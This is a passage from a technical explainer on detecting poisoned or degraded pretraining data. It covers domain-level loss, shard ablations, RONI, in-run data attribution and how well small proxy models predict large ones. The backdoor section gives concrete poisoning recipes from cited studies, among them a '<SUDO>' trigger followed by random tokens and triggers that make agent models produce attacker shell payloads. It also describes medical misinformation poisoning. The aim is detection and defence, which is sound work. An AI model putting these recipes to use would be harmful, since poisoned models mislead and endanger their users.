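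Comparing each domain's score with a trusted reference model's score on the same domain is more useful. Magnusson and colleagues ordered the domains from easiest to hardest by the median score of all six models, then examined the gaps between models. The gap between the models trained on The Pile and RedPajama, two of the mixed corpora, was nearly constant across the 100 Reddit forums, while the gaps for the Common Crawl models were irregular. A developer could compare a suspect model with a reference in the same way. A similar rise in loss in every domain suggests general harm, from data or from something else in the training process, while a rise in a few related domains suggests bad or missing text on that subject.

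With hundreds of domains, some will look worse by chance. If each has a 1% probability of crossing the developer's threshold in a healthy run, five or six of the 546 will cross it on average at each checkpoint. Comparing related domains helps rule out chance, since a rise in loss on one programming language could easily be luck, but a rise on thirty of them at once probably isn't.

A temporary problem in training can also look like bad data. The RedPajama model's perplexity on several sources jumped at its last checkpoint, and Magnusson and colleagues think this may be because the checkpoint came just after a small spike in the training loss. They advise comparing checkpoints only at the same fraction of the planned training steps. Many runs lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, towards the end, and this improves the loss. A model halfway through its run will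 therefore look unfairly bad next to a finished one.

Even a reliable change in a domain's loss may be weak evidence about the skill the domain's name suggests. Among the forums that Paloma includes for their toxic language, perplexity mostly followed document length. Short posts from Gab, a social network, had high perplexity, while long 4chan threads had low perplexity because they gave the model more context. In a preliminary comparison with ordinary benchmarks, lower loss on some sources was associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. Paloma also covers only English and code, so a developer who used nothing else would not notice a model getting worse at Portuguese.

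### Backdoors

Scoring by domain doesn't help much against a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on text without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment on backdoors in pretraining. In this joint project, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

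The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A hundred documents didn't work reliably for any model, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

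Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of what a 13-billion-parameter model trained on. If their only effect were to replace good text, then by the scaling laws described earlier, that model's loss would rise by about a ten-millionth of a nat, which is too small for any held-out set to detect.

The study measured the perplexity of text the models generated, not held-out loss. The team gave each model the beginnings of 300 clean texts, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of its continuations. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models that had seen 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A rise of 50 was enough to make the writing noticeably worse. Anthropic's charts show that without the trigger, perplexity stayed flat and low throughout training, at about 25 to 50 for the smallest models and under about 30 for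 the two largest sizes.

Perplexity on a model's own output measures how random that output is. A broken model that only repeated one phrase would score close to 1, the best possible perplexity, even if it predicted real text very badly. The flat lines therefore show that the backdoored models kept writing normally when the trigger was absent, but not that their loss on clean text stayed the same. The main experiment also included no unpoisoned models for comparison.

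The same team made a more direct comparison with Pythia, a family of openly documented models. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version after 142,000 steps, near the end of its training, and trained it on five batches of entirely poisoned data. The poison taught it to switch from English to German after a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. They then trained it on clean data for 995 more steps and ran eight standard benchmarks on the backdoored model and the original. The largest change was a drop of one percentage point on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The team's own rerun of the original model had differed from its published LogiQA score by 1.5 points, so the drop could not be distinguished from the test's ordinary variation.

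*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a more dangerous behaviour. It compares poisoned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with one clean model of each size, from pretraining through three later training stages. The poison rates include 0.1%. The poisoned models matched the clean ones in capability at every stage. One evaluation made ordinary requests that called for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Without the trigger, a few poisoned models produced the attacker's payload straight after pretraining, in at most 0.02% of samples, and none did in the later stages.

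The best way to check for a backdoor is to try to trigger it. A held-out set can be used for this if the developer has a candidate trigger, such as a strange string that keeps recurring in a suspect shard. The developer inserts the string into clean passages and measures the loss on the words that follow. The loss should change little in a model without the backdoor, but with the gibberish backdoor it might jump from around 2 nats to 10, a difference large enough to detect with a handful of passages.

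Finding the trigger string is the hard part. Souly and colleagues list several methods proposed by others. Some look for unusual tokens, which produces false alarms because real text has many of them too. Others use a generative model to reconstruct possible triggers, look for suspicious neurons, or train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. A developer may not always need the exact phrase. When the Pythia model had just learned its backdoor, it also switched to German after some phrases that resembled the trigger. More clean training largely removed this behavior, while the real trigger kept part of its effect. Souly and colleagues note that poisoning early in the run therefore makes a backdoor harder to detect. A developer would do better to test soon after a suspect shard than to wait for the finished model.

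However, a negative result at that point is not conclusive. In one test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger was a rare string placed at a random position in the prompt. For one of the two kinds of poison, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload in 1.1% of single attempts after pretraining and 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. If attempts were independent, a tester who knew the trigger and tried it 32 times on the pretrained model would have about a 30% chance of seeing the payload at least once. Developers should therefore test with many samples and repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

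### False facts

A false fact needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject may get the wrong answer. The held-out loss still barely changes, because so few tokens depend on any one fact. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the held-out medical text is the name of the drug that treats a certain disease, and that poisoning cuts the model's probability for the right name from 0.6 to 0.2. The loss on that token rises by ln 3, or 1.1 nats, which raises the average loss on medical text by 0.00011. If medical text is 2% of the held-out set, the overall loss rises by 0.000002. Scoring by domain makes the increase 50 times larger, but it is still far too small to detect.

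Much of the loss comes from common words. When Magnusson and colleagues broke down the loss of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model on text from popular websites, 5% of the vocabulary entries accounted for roughly half of it. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by predicting everyday language better, whether or not it has learned correct medical facts. Training on fluent prose that contains false statements may even improve those everyday predictions.

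In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety website. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that misinformation at 0.001% of the training data raised the rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Benchmarks and held-out loss are different measures, but given the arithmetic above, held-out loss would very likely miss this poison too.

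The usual solution is a factual probe, a question or sentence that tests one fact. The developer can give the model a sentence with a gap and compare the probabilities of the true and false answers. In the drug example, suppose the poison also raises the probability of a wrong name from 0.1 to 0.5. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's then falls from 1.8 to −0.9, so the wrong name is now more likely. The probe clearly detects the poisoning, which changed the held-out loss by only two millionths of a nat.

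A probe doesn't need many questions if they cover the right subject. The endorsement test by Graf and colleagues, a probe of this kind, separated their largest poisoned model from a clean one by 11 percentage points. With 400 independent pairs for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so a gap of about three standard errors would be easy to detect.

Alber and colleagues checked the models' free-form answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records relations between things such as drugs and diseases. Their system caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about one in five of the answers it flagged were false alarms. These false alarms would matter less to a developer who asked the suspect model and a trusted one the same questions and compared how many answers the system flagged for each.

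The later article *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites the misinformation result and concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a model is safe. It recommends testing for deliberate misinformation, checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases, and monitoring how often models invent things.

Someone still has to choose which facts to test. Medicine has unusually good databases to check against, but many other subjects, such as company reputations or how to use a new software library, have none. A developer can write private probes for the subjects where errors would do the most harm and keep them as secret as the held-out set, because an attacker who had read them could poison a neighbouring subject instead. These tests would still miss a false claim about a rare disease that nobody thought to include.

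## How can a small training run test a new data shard?

A developer can test a shard by comparing the held-out loss of proxy runs with and without it, a method called shard ablation. With three runs of each kind, the developer can usually detect a rise in loss of about 0.01 nats. In experiments by Subramanyam and colleagues, a rise that large required roughly 5% random tokens. Detecting subtler degradation requires many more runs or a larger share of the suspect data in the training mix.

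### The procedure

The developer first fixes a baseline recipe, which covers the model's size and architecture, the tokeniser, the learning-rate schedule and a sample of trusted data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built *DataComp-LM*, a public benchmark in which participants keep the training recipe fixed and change only the data. They built it because researchers had often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, compute or settings, so nobody could tell which difference had caused the result.

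The developer then sets up two groups of runs, a control arm that uses the baseline recipe and a test arm that uses the same recipe with the shard included. Both arms train on the same number of tokens, since extra training lowers the loss by itself. The shard's text should be spread evenly through the run, because its position can change the result. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found signs that the data a model sees late in training has a disproportionate influence on the final model. A bad shard placed at the start could therefore seem less harmful than it is.

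Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, because run-to-run noise limits what the test can detect. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.

At the end, the developer scores all the models on the frozen held-out set, overall and by domain, rather than comparing their training losses. *OLMoE* (2024), which compares two data mixtures in this way, notes that a lower training loss only suggests that a dataset is easier to learn.

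The developer should choose the rejection threshold before the runs begin, for example a rise of 0.008 nats in the average loss. Someone who has already paid for a shard can easily excuse a rise of 0.01. Adding seeds until the average drops below the threshold is just as bad, because some harmful shards will eventually pass by luck.

### Adding the shard or replacing other data

If both arms train on the same number of tokens, the shard must displace some other text. The developer can shrink every existing source slightly or replace one source with the shard. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) uses the second design. It replaced the "high-quality" part of a baseline mixture with its new data, measured the loss again, and used the results to predict the performance of a model with 8 billion parameters. The second design suits a shard that would replace a particular source.

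Both designs compare the shard with the text it displaced, so they can't distinguish useless data from harmful data. Suppose the control arm trains on 10 billion tokens of baseline text, and the test arm on 9.5 billion plus 0.5 billion from the shard. With the printed Chinchilla coefficients, removing 5% of the baseline tokens raises the loss by about 0.009 nats, so the test arm would do that much worse even if the shard had no effect on the model.

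A third arm, trained on the 9.5 billion baseline tokens alone, distinguishes a harmful shard from one that is only less useful than ordinary text. If the test arm's loss is higher than the third arm's, the shard is harmful. If it falls between the losses of the other two arms, the shard helps, but less than ordinary text would. Because the third arm is a shorter run, its learning-rate schedule has to be compressed to match. The differences in loss are also close to the smallest that a few seeds can detect.

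A good shard can fail the test if the held-out text is too narrow. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compares models of 1.71 billion parameters trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a subset that a classifier had rated as educational. Training on the subset raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. On the Paloma benchmark, however, the FineWeb-Edu model generally had higher perplexity on broad web text and lower perplexity on Wikipedia and academic papers. A developer who checked only the loss on web pages would have rejected FineWeb-Edu despite its higher scores on MMLU and ARC.

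### Reject on negative impact

The idea of testing training data by its effect on a model predates large language models. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled email how strongly each word suggests spam. Their "dictionary attack" sent messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, so that a filter trained on them as spam learned to treat everyday vocabulary as suspicious. One version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages.

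The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each incoming message separately. It draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail. It trains one spam filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the validation messages. It does this five times, averages the change in mistakes, and discards the new message if the average increase is too large.

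Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attacks. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack without a false alarm. In a later, larger test, the group set the threshold from the normal variation among trusted messages, and RONI wrongly rejected about 3% of harmless mail.

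RONI worked partly because its training sets were small. One new message among 21 is nearly 5% of the training set, so its effect is easy to see. The same message would have far less influence in a set of 10,000. Someone testing a shard can similarly give it a much larger share of a proxy run than it will have in the final mixture.

RONI failed against "focused" attacks, which fill spam with the words of one email that the attacker wants blocked, such as a competitor's bid. The harm appears only when that email arrives, and the validation messages contain nothing like it. A held-out set misses false facts and backdoors for the same reason.

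RONI also misses harm that is spread across many messages. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) notes that poisoned items may evade it if they have little effect individually and cause errors only in combination. The same can happen with shards. Suppose 20 suppliers each provide 5% of a mixture, and 2% of each delivery is random tokens. If the loss rises in proportion to the share of random tokens, at the rate Subramanyam and colleagues measured with 10 billion training tokens, each delivery adds less than 0.0002 nats, and all 20 together add 0.0036. A developer testing the deliveries one at a time would accept them all, so it helps to test the whole mixture against a trusted one as well.

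RONI also needs too many training runs and gives no rule for choosing the random subsets, according to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022). Training a spam filter on 20 emails takes almost no time, but nobody could train a pair of language models for each of several billion documents, so developers test whole shards or sources.

### How open data teams run ablations

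Several teams that publish their training data also describe how they tested it. They wanted to improve the data rather than detect sabotage, and they mostly judged it by benchmark scores instead of held-out loss, but the design is the same. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models for FineWeb, using an estimated 80,000 hours on H100 processors. They trained two models for each version of the dataset, with different seeds and different random samples of the text. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses three random samples and reports the average and standard deviation. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reduces noise by averaging accuracy over the last ten checkpoints of each run.

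*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of small test. For pretraining data, the Olmo team trained many very small models on different mixtures. For midtraining, a later stage on 100 billion carefully chosen tokens, they used "microanneals", in which a pretrained model trains a little further while the learning rate falls. To test a new source, they trained one copy of the model on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion web tokens, and another copy on 10 billion web tokens. The team ran more than 80 microanneals to choose among 25 sources of mathematical text.

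| Team | Parameters | Tokens per run | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | 1.71 billion | 28 or 350 billion | Two runs with different seeds and samples |
| *GneissWeb* | 1.4 billion | 35 or 350 billion | Three random samples, with standard deviation |
| Li and colleagues | 412 million to 6.9 billion | 8.2 to 276 billion | A core score from 22 low-variance tasks |
| *TBDFiltering* | 270 million to 4 billion | 172 billion | Average of the last ten checkpoints |
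| *Olmo 3*, swarms | 30 million | 3 billion | A formula fitted to many runs |

Averaging checkpoints protects less against noise than adding seeds does. In the *TBDFiltering* runs, the ten checkpoints were 50 steps apart, so they all came from a short stretch at the end of a single run. Averaging them smooths out step-to-step fluctuations, but a run with an unlucky seed would look bad at all ten.

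Teams also choose benchmarks that give reliable results on small models, which could leave some damage undetected. Penedo and colleagues kept only tests whose scores varied little between runs on different samples, improved steadily during training, and were better than chance for small models. The Olmo team measured the noise of each benchmark on the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and removed the noisiest, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. These choices are sensible for comparing good datasets, but an attacker who knew about them could target a skill that only the discarded tests measure.

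Ablations can reveal unintended damage to a dataset. Penedo and colleagues at first removed near-duplicate pages across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, working from newest to oldest. They expected a clear improvement, but the models barely improved. To find out why, they trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot's text that had survived and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own. The surviving text produced the worse model, and samples of it contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text. Deduplicating across snapshots had concentrated the bad pages, so the team fixed the problem by deduplicating each snapshot separately.

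In that test, however, the training data consisted entirely of the suspect text. The same pages would have been much harder to detect if they had made up only 1% of a mixture.

### The smallest detectable difference

Let s be the standard deviation of the final held-out loss across seeds, and n the number of runs in each arm. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s × √(2/n). If the developer rejects a shard when its arm is 1.96 standard errors worse, a shard that makes no difference has a 2.5% chance of rejection. A shard whose true harm is exactly at that threshold gets caught only half the time, because noise lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. Catching harm 80% of the time requires a further 0.84 standard errors, which gives

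d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where d is the smallest difference the test detects 80% of the time. With s = 0.005 nats and three runs per arm, the threshold is 0.008 nats and d is about 0.011.

| Runs per arm | d if s = 0.003 | d if s = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0084 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.0053 | 0.0089 |
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.0063 |
| 20 | 0.0027 | 0.0044 |

These values are optimistic when n is small, because the formula assumes that the developer already knows s. With three runs per arm, the developer must estimate s from only six runs, and Student's t-test accounts for the added uncertainty by raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors. For s = 0.005, this raises d to about 0.015. A developer can avoid most of this increase by running the baseline recipe perhaps 20 times up front and using the resulting estimate of s for every later shard tested with the same recipe.

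The table shows how much bad data a shard ablation would miss. Subramanyam and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens, and s was about 0.003, so three runs per arm could detect a loss increase as small as 0.0069. With 5% random tokens, the loss rose by 0.009. If the increase is proportional to the share of random tokens, the test could detect as little as about 4% random tokens in the mixture.

Smaller rates quickly require more compute because the number of runs grows with the square of the precision. At 0.5% random tokens, loss would rise by 0.0009 nats, and detecting that would take about 174 runs per arm. Li and colleagues estimate that their smallest run, a 412-million-parameter model trained on 8.2 billion tokens, takes 26 H100 hours. The 348 runs across both arms would therefore take about 9,000 H100 hours, a ninth of FineWeb's ablation budget, which a large developer could manage.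 If harm instead falls with the square of the poison rate, loss would rise by 0.00009 nats, and the test would need about 17,000 runs per arm.

Increasing the shard's share of the test mixture usually takes less compute than adding runs. Suppose a shard will make up 1% of the final mixture. Giving it 20% of the test arm multiplies its effect by 20 if harm is proportional to the share, and matching that gain in sensitivity by adding runs would take 400 times as many runs. *Olmo 3* gives the new source half of the tokens in its microanneals.

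A large dose can also make good data look bad. For example, a mixture that is 20% Japanese will usually do worse on English text. The control arm should therefore contain the same share of trusted text of the same kind. Even then, the test measures the harm only at that dose, and experiments by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan suggest that harm does not always shrink in proportion to the dose. The result may also not apply to a much larger model, which depends partly on the learning rate.

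### Finding one bad shard among many

A developer who knows that a group of shards contains a bad one, but not which one, can find it by repeated halving. The developer divides 64 shards into two groups of 32 and trains proxy models on each. The group with the higher loss probably contains the bad shard, so the developer divides that group in two and repeats the test. Narrowing 64 shards to one takes six rounds, or 36 runs with three seeds for each group. Testing all 64 shards separately against a shared control arm, also with three seeds each, would take 195 runs.

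The first round is the hardest because the bad shard is only one thirty-second of its group, and its share doubles each round after that. If the shard is all random tokens, the loss rises in proportion to the shard's share, and s is 0.003, then the group with the bad shard has a loss about 0.0056 higher than the other group in the first round. The developer then picks the right half about 99% of the time.

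A shard that does a tenth as much harm usually goes undetected. In the first round, the half containing it comes out worse only about 59% of the time, slightly better than chance, and the search picks the correct half in all six rounds only about 32% of the time. After one wrong choice, the search can't find the bad shard because every later round tests only clean shards.

Larger pools make the dilution worse. With 1,024 shards, the search takes ten rounds, and a bad shard makes up only 1/512 of its group in the first round. Such a search would find even a shard made entirely of random tokens only about 21% of the time. The developer can improve the odds by starting with smaller groups or by using most of the seeds in the early rounds.

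Halving also assumes that only one shard is bad. If an attacker has put bad text in many shards, both halves may contain about the same amount, and models trained on them will have about the same loss. The losses can also differ when neither half is bad. For example, a model trained on the half with more code may do worse on a held-out set that is mostly prose, so the developer should balance the halves by source and language before each round.

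Training on many different mixtures is an alternative to halving. *Olmo 3* trained a swarm of models on random proportions of each source, then fitted a formula for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from those proportions. A harmful source should be associated with worse scores across the swarm. As a rule of thumb, *Olmo 3* trained five models for each source. Chen, Murray and colleagues, who developed the mixing method for *Olmo 3*, found in *Olmix* (2026) that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their own recipe uses three times the number of sources plus three, which is 195 runs for 64 sources. The runs take little compute because the models have only 30 million parameters, but they found that models of 1 million parameters were too small to rank mixtures reliably.

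They also developed a way to update a mixture without repeating the whole search. It keeps the relative shares of the existing sources fixed, treats them as a single source, and searches only for the best share of whatever has changed. In a sequence of five changes to the data, this took 74% fewer proxy runs than a full search each time and kept 95% of the improvement. Testing one new shard involves only two components, the old mixture and the shard, and takes nine runs under the recipe. If the best share is close to zero, the developer has a reason to inspect the shard, though it may be harmless, perhaps because it repeats what the old mixture already contains.

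Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and replaced 1.8% of the text with material for the experiments, which covered subjects such as memorisation, fictional facts and backdoors. Each experiment had its own test. The retrained model's overall performance barely differed from the original's. They also continued training from existing checkpoints to check whether the experiments interfered with one another, and found negligible effects.

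A developer could test ten suspect shards in one run this way, but only with a separate probe for each, because they couldn't tell from a rise in the general loss which shard was responsible.

### Scoring data during a single run

The methods so far compare separate runs. Data attribution methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's performance, and newer versions do this while the model trains. Many of these methods are based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. A member's share is its average contribution to all the groups it could have joined. Applying the rule directly to training data would require retraining the model on a huge number of subsets.

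Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid the retraining by scoring data at each step. The method is easiest to follow for plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, the vector that shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and let g_val be the gradient of the loss on the held-out set. With learning rate η, one step changes the parameters by −η × Σ gᵢ. To a first approximation, it lowers the held-out loss by

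η × Σ (gᵢ · g_val)

where the dot multiplies the two vectors parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Each example's contributions simply add, so an example makes the same contribution whichever others are in the batch. Its Shapley value for that step is therefore η × (gᵢ · g_val), and its total score is the sum over all the steps in which it appears.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a held-out gradient of (0.3, −0.1). A useful training example with gradient (0.5, 0.2) has a dot product of 0.13 and lowers the held-out loss by 0.0013. A harmful one with gradient (−0.4, 0.3) has a dot product of −0.15 and raises the loss by 0.0015. Adding up such scores for all the text in a shard gives a score for the shard.

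Wang and colleagues report that the most efficient version of their method adds negligible time to training. It can therefore score the data of a full pretraining run, where a second run for comparison would take far too much compute. The scoring also doesn't require comparing runs with different seeds.

The original In-Run Data Shapley method applied only to stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients, so each example affects how much the others change the model, and their contributions can't just be added together. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) identifies this problem and adapts the method to Adam.

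Another limit is that the held-out data must exist before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. A clean set that the developer has already frozen meets this requirement, but a probe written halfway through a run to test for a suspected falsehood does not. The software can score later text against the new probe, but it can't score text the model has already seen unless the developer retrains from an earlier checkpoint.

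A poor shard may still get a positive score, because almost any readable English lowers the loss of an untrained model, even if the shard contributes less than the text it displaced. Scores are more useful for comparing shards that the model saw at about the same point in training, since later data usually lowers the loss less. The method also credits each step only with its immediate effect, so if bad text makes the model learn more slowly from the good text that follows, the good text gets the lower scores.

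This method would probably miss backdoors too. Text that teaches a model to respond to a rare trigger changes the parameters in ways that hardly affect predictions on ordinary text, so the dot product of its gradient with the held-out gradient should be close to zero, as it is for harmless but irrelevant text. For general degradation, in-run scores could at least narrow the search. A developer with 64 shards could run separate ablations on the four with the lowest scores, which would take 15 runs with three seeds and a shared control arm.

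## Does a small run's verdict hold for a large model?

Small runs usually show which of two datasets is better when the datasets differ a lot. In the largest public test, comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the same result as comparing models with about 1 billion parameters for roughly 80% of such pairs. That test compared whole datasets that people had tried to make good. Judging a single shard by ablation is harder, because a bad shard may make up only 1% of the mixture, and the harm it does can depend on the size of the model.

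### How often small and large models agree

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets at 14 model sizes with three random seeds for each combination. The sizes range from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 100 billion tokens.

The team calls each dataset a data recipe, since many of them are variations on the same ingredients. Some are well-known corpora, such as C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are versions of the Dolma corpus without its code or Reddit posts, versions of the DCLM web corpus with stricter filters, and blends of Dolma and DCLM in steps of 25%. The project used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours, ten times as many as the FineWeb ablations.

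The team measured agreement by decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs in which the recipe that scores higher at the small size also has the higher average score over three seeds at the largest size. Suppose the small models rank three recipes A, B, C and the large models rank them B, A, C. The rankings differ on A and B but match on the other two pairs, so decision accuracy is 67%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

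The 25 recipes make 300 pairs. Comparing the average accuracy of the 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks identified the right winner in about 80% of the pairs. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the compute needed to train the largest.

Noise may explain some of the 60 wrong picks, because decision accuracy gives the same weight to a pair of recipes that differ by a tenth of a point as to a pair that differ by ten. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some recipes on most benchmarks. If both recipes in a pair vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A recipe that is truly better by one point would then score higher in a pair of full-size runs only about 64% of the time.

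A developer could instead train several small sizes and extrapolate. Magnusson and colleagues fitted a curve for each recipe that predicts loss from compute, C:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into benchmark accuracy, and chose the recipe with the higher predicted accuracy at the largest size. None of the eight versions of this method they tried made better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute, even though extrapolation, unlike a single-size ranking, can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow. The most accurate version's predictions for the largest models were off by 2.6 points on average, enough to reverse the order of many close pairs.

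Ranking recipes at a single size works well, which suggests that recipes seldom overtake one another. However, the team often saw the recipes' trends cross, and could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

### How small a proxy can be

How small a proxy model can be and still be useful depends on how it is scored. Accuracy is a poor measure for tiny models because it changes only when the right answer becomes the model's top choice. If a better dataset raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.01 to 0.05 while a wrong answer stays at 0.10, the model has improved but its accuracy hasn't changed.

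Magnusson and colleagues therefore also scored the small models by the average probability they gave to the right answer. With this kind of score, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, using 0.01% of the largest model's compute. That is roughly the compute of a 10-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. As the small models approached the full size, their benchmark accuracy became the better predictor again. On two mathematics benchmarks, no score from the small models predicted the large models' accuracy much better than chance.

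Another score that worked well at small sizes was the total probability of all the answer choices, right and wrong. It may work because a model trained on text about a subject gives even the wrong answers a higher probability. This score would be a bad choice for detecting false facts, because poison that moves 0.3 of the probability from the right answer to a wrong one leaves the total unchanged.

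In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) compared losses instead of benchmark rankings. They used ten training datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection algorithms. On each dataset they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and proxies with as few as 40 million. They then measured the loss on six kinds of test text and checked whether the datasets that produced a low loss for the proxy also did so for the reference model.

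The losses of a proxy with 57 million parameters, which takes 1/175 of the reference model's compute, were generally highly correlated with the reference model's losses. Some proxies tracked the reference model well even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. With 40 million parameters and 1/370 of the compute, the correlation stayed high on two general text collections, C4 and the Pile, but was weaker on two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Held-out sets of ordinary text therefore seem to work with smaller proxies than sets of factual questions do.

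Shrinking the proxy hurt results sooner when Khaddaj and colleagues used it for a finer task, selecting individual training examples. They estimated how much each example helped a proxy, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the most helpful ones. The selected text always gave better results than a random selection, but the advantage began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute. Proxies with less than a hundredth of the large model's compute could still rank whole datasets. Finding one bad shard is a finer task than ranking datasets but a coarser one than selecting examples.

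### How the learning rate changes the ranking

A proxy can also give the wrong verdict because of its training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes the current practice of training every proxy with the same settings for fairness. After choosing a dataset, a company tunes the settings of the large run to suit it, so the relevant question is which dataset gives the best large model after tuning.

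The team tested 23 recipes, including mixtures with different sources, filters and deduplication rules. The proxies had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the large models had 774 million and about 1 billion. For each recipe, the team tuned the large model over a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

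A small change in the learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better in a proxy run. In one test, 125-million-parameter models trained on DCLM had a lower loss than models trained on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At a slightly higher learning rate, the models trained on the stricter version had the lower loss. Both rates were typical choices, and the order reversed on downstream benchmarks too.

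The effect can be much larger than the harm a developer hopes to detect. Wang and colleagues also compared six blends of text that an automatic filter had rated as more or less natural. At a learning rate of 0.003, a blend with 30% low-rated text looked best. After tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 nats higher than that of a blend with 50%. That gap is over five times the harm that Subramanyam and colleagues measured from 5% random tokens.

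The proposed remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. The team measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the proxy and the tuned large model rank the recipes identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. At the usual learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75. With a much smaller rate, it rose above 0.95 for a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target.

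Wang and colleagues give the tiny learning rate as 10⁻⁵ in their introduction but as 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the chart that shows the result. The inconsistency doesn't affect the main finding, because they recommend rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and the correlation exceeded 0.92 for all three proxy architectures at rates below 10⁻⁴. A developer copying the method should still try both values.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a proxy with a rank correlation of 0.75 orders roughly 78% of pairs correctly (its decision accuracy), and one with 0.95 orders roughly 90% correctly. The 78% is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, whose models used learning rates that depended on their size but not on their data. The two studies used different recipes and scores, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

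To see why the learning rate matters, consider a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the held-out loss, H the matrix that describes how the held-out loss curves, and η the learning rate. The change in the held-out loss is approximately

−η × (g_val · g) + (η²/2) × gᵀHg

The first-order term, in η, contains the dot product that In-Run Data Shapley uses to score text. The second-order term, in η², accounts for the curvature of the loss, which can make a large step overshoot.

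Suppose recipe A has a dot product of 1.0 and a curvature term gᵀHg of 10, and recipe B has 0.8 and 2. At η = 0.01, one step lowers the loss by 0.0095 with A and 0.0079 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, it lowers the loss by 0.05 with A and 0.07 with B. The order reverses at

η = 2 × (difference in dot products) / (difference in curvature terms)

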